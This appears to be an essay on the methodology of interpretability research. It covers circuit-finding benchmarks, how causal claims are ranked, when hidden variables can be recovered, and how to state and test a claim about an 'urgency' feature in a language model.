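One part of the benchmark scores methods for finding circuits. It measures how strongly a circuit favours the right answer, on a scale where 0 is the model with everything deleted and 1 is the full model. Researchers had used this measure for two different purposes, so Mueller and colleagues turned it into two scores. If a method leaves out components that push the model towards wrong answers, its circuit might get 1.2. One score rewards the method because the circuit performs better than the full model, and the other penalises it because the circuit omits part of what the model does. Both scores average over circuits of many sizes, so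 a method can't do well just by choosing a convenient size.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a network with a known circuit for the names task, so they could compare the connections a method selects with the correct ones. We would need many networks like this, with different known mechanisms, to measure a false-pass rate.

The other part of the benchmark specifies an algorithm that includes a hypothesised variable and scores how well a method locates that variable in a model. Distributed alignment search did best, and features from sparse autoencoders were no better than individual neurons. The comparison is useful if the models contain the variables.

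The carry digit is one of these variables, and a stretched map can score well on it by finding a parasite. Researchers who judged methods only by this score would favour the method that was best at finding parasites. Mueller and colleagues could reduce the problem by also scoring each method on a false variable, such as a carry worth 3, and subtracting that score from the first.

### Which variables we can recover

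*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should match their claims to their evidence. A paper should specify the exact quantity it estimates, the interventions it uses, and the equivalence class, the set of explanations its evidence can't distinguish.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised a three-rung ladder for classifying claims. On the lowest rung, a researcher finds that certain activations predict when a model refuses a request. On the middle rung, changing those activations changes how often it refuses. The top rung concerns single cases, such as whether a particular change would have made the model refuse a harmful request it actually answered. Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one.

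I think counterfactual claims about a single case are easier to establish inside a network than Joshi and colleagues suggest. They say such claims require a model of the hidden factors behind the case. But if a network has fixed weights and no randomness, we can rerun it on the same request with one activation changed. Their point is stronger when the claim is about "honesty" or "harmfulness", because we then have to decide which other properties to hold fixed.

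Joshi and colleagues also used a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, to classify 186 claims from 50 papers. In 53.5% of the claims it could score, the wording allowed a stronger reading than the method supports. Treating conventional phrases more leniently reduced this to 47%. When seven models repeated the classification with a fixed prompt, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%, so "about half" is only a rough estimate. This disagreement isn't surprising, because the paper's own guide for annotators puts "encodes" on the top rung, while its checklist for researchers puts it on the bottom one.

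The most exact part of their proposal comes from causal representation learning, which studies when we can recover hidden variables from data. Without further assumptions we can't, because any reversible mixing of the recovered variables would account for the data equally well. According to *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026), the best result we can normally hope for matches each recovered variable to exactly one true variable, though possibly in a different order and on different scales. A weaker result recovers groups of variables without separating the members of each group.

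For example, suppose a layer has two activations, *a*₁ = *n* + *t* and *a*₂ = *n* − *t*, where *n* is the number of the subject and *t* is the tense of the verb. We compare pairs of sentences without knowing what changed between them:

- If only the number changes, the activations move along the direction (1, 1).
- If only the tense changes, they move along (1, −1).
- If both change by the same amount, they move along (1, 0).

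Given enough pairs where only number or only tense changes, we find two directions and can separate the two variables, although we still have to find out which is which. If number and tense always change together, we find only the direction (1, 0), however many pairs we use, and mistake a mixture of the two for a single feature.

Sparse shift autoencoders, which Joshi and colleagues use as their main example, learn from pairs that differ in an unknown number of concepts. When the method's assumptions hold, the autoencoders recover the concepts that vary, except for their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the autoencoders can't recover either one separately.

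Interventions can also separate variables. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) describes a result by Squires and colleagues for hidden variables that affect one another linearly and that we observe through a linear function. One perfect intervention on each variable, which cuts it off from its usual causes, is enough to recover them all, and in the worst case we need that many. Other results allow non-linear functions but make different assumptions.

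Researchers can rarely be sure that such assumptions hold for a language model. They often test a method on artificial data, where they know the true variables, and use a score to decide whether the method has recovered them. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) warns that these scores can mislead when their assumptions don't fit the data or the method.

Even if a method is guaranteed to recover a variable, recovering it doesn't show that the network uses it. For example, pairs of sentences that differ only in gender could help us find the unused gender neuron from *Parasite Features*, and we would be right that it records gender. Joshi and colleagues accept this and say that showing use requires a separate intervention. Their conditions help with the problem of rival candidates, but a feature can meet them without affecting the model's behaviour.

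### One claim in four forms

Suppose a language model sorts messages to a clinic into those a doctor should see now and those that can wait. A researcher claims that layer 12 contains an urgency feature. This invented claim could mean any of the following, from weakest to strongest, with each form adding to the one before:

| Claim | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Some invertible map of layer 12 has a coordinate that plays the urgency role in every swap. | The model sorts a message wrongly, or an urgent and a routine message produce identical activations. |
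| A linear map that we fit to some messages also works on others, and the same search does much worse for control properties, such as whether the message mentions a child. | Accuracy on the other messages is no better than at an idle location, or the control properties do about as well. |
| The model depends on this direction in ordinary runs. | Deleting the direction leaves the model's decisions unchanged. |
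| This direction, fixed in advance, predicts the model's decisions on messages from another clinic, including its mistakes. | The predictions are no better than those from a simple list of alarming words. |

A single wrong decision by the network would refute the weakest claim, because swapping a message with itself leaves the answer wrong under any map. A failed search for a map wouldn't refute it, since a better search might find one. If the network sorts every message correctly and keeps all the information about it, the theorem practically guarantees the claim, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.

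The claim about linear maps excludes many more networks, but a parasite could satisfy it if the researcher chose poor controls. The claim about ordinary runs excludes most parasites, and it would also be false of a model with a backup copy of the urgency signal.

The strongest claim adds the kind of prediction that Geiger and colleagues expect of an explanation. Fixing the direction in advance also matters, because trying more directions makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. Suppose each direction has a 1 in 20 chance of passing the test in a network without the variable. If the researcher tries 20 independent directions and reports the best, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The likelihood ratio then falls from 18 to less than 1.6.

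*What Would Falsify It?* took a similar precaution. The researchers first built one direction from the average of several examples, but a single example supplied 84% of the average, and the direction failed a check on new data. They abandoned it before running any interventions and chose its replacement before seeing any causal results.

A stricter claim can also fail when the network does have the variable. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the strongest claim holds for 45% of networks with an urgency variable and 0.5% of those without one. A success would then have a likelihood ratio of 90. But the claim would fail for 55% of networks with the variable and 99.5% of those without it, so a failure would only cut the odds that the variable is present roughly in half. A researcher whose direction fails at the second clinic should give up the claim about that direction, but can still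 reasonably suspect that the model represents urgency in some other way.
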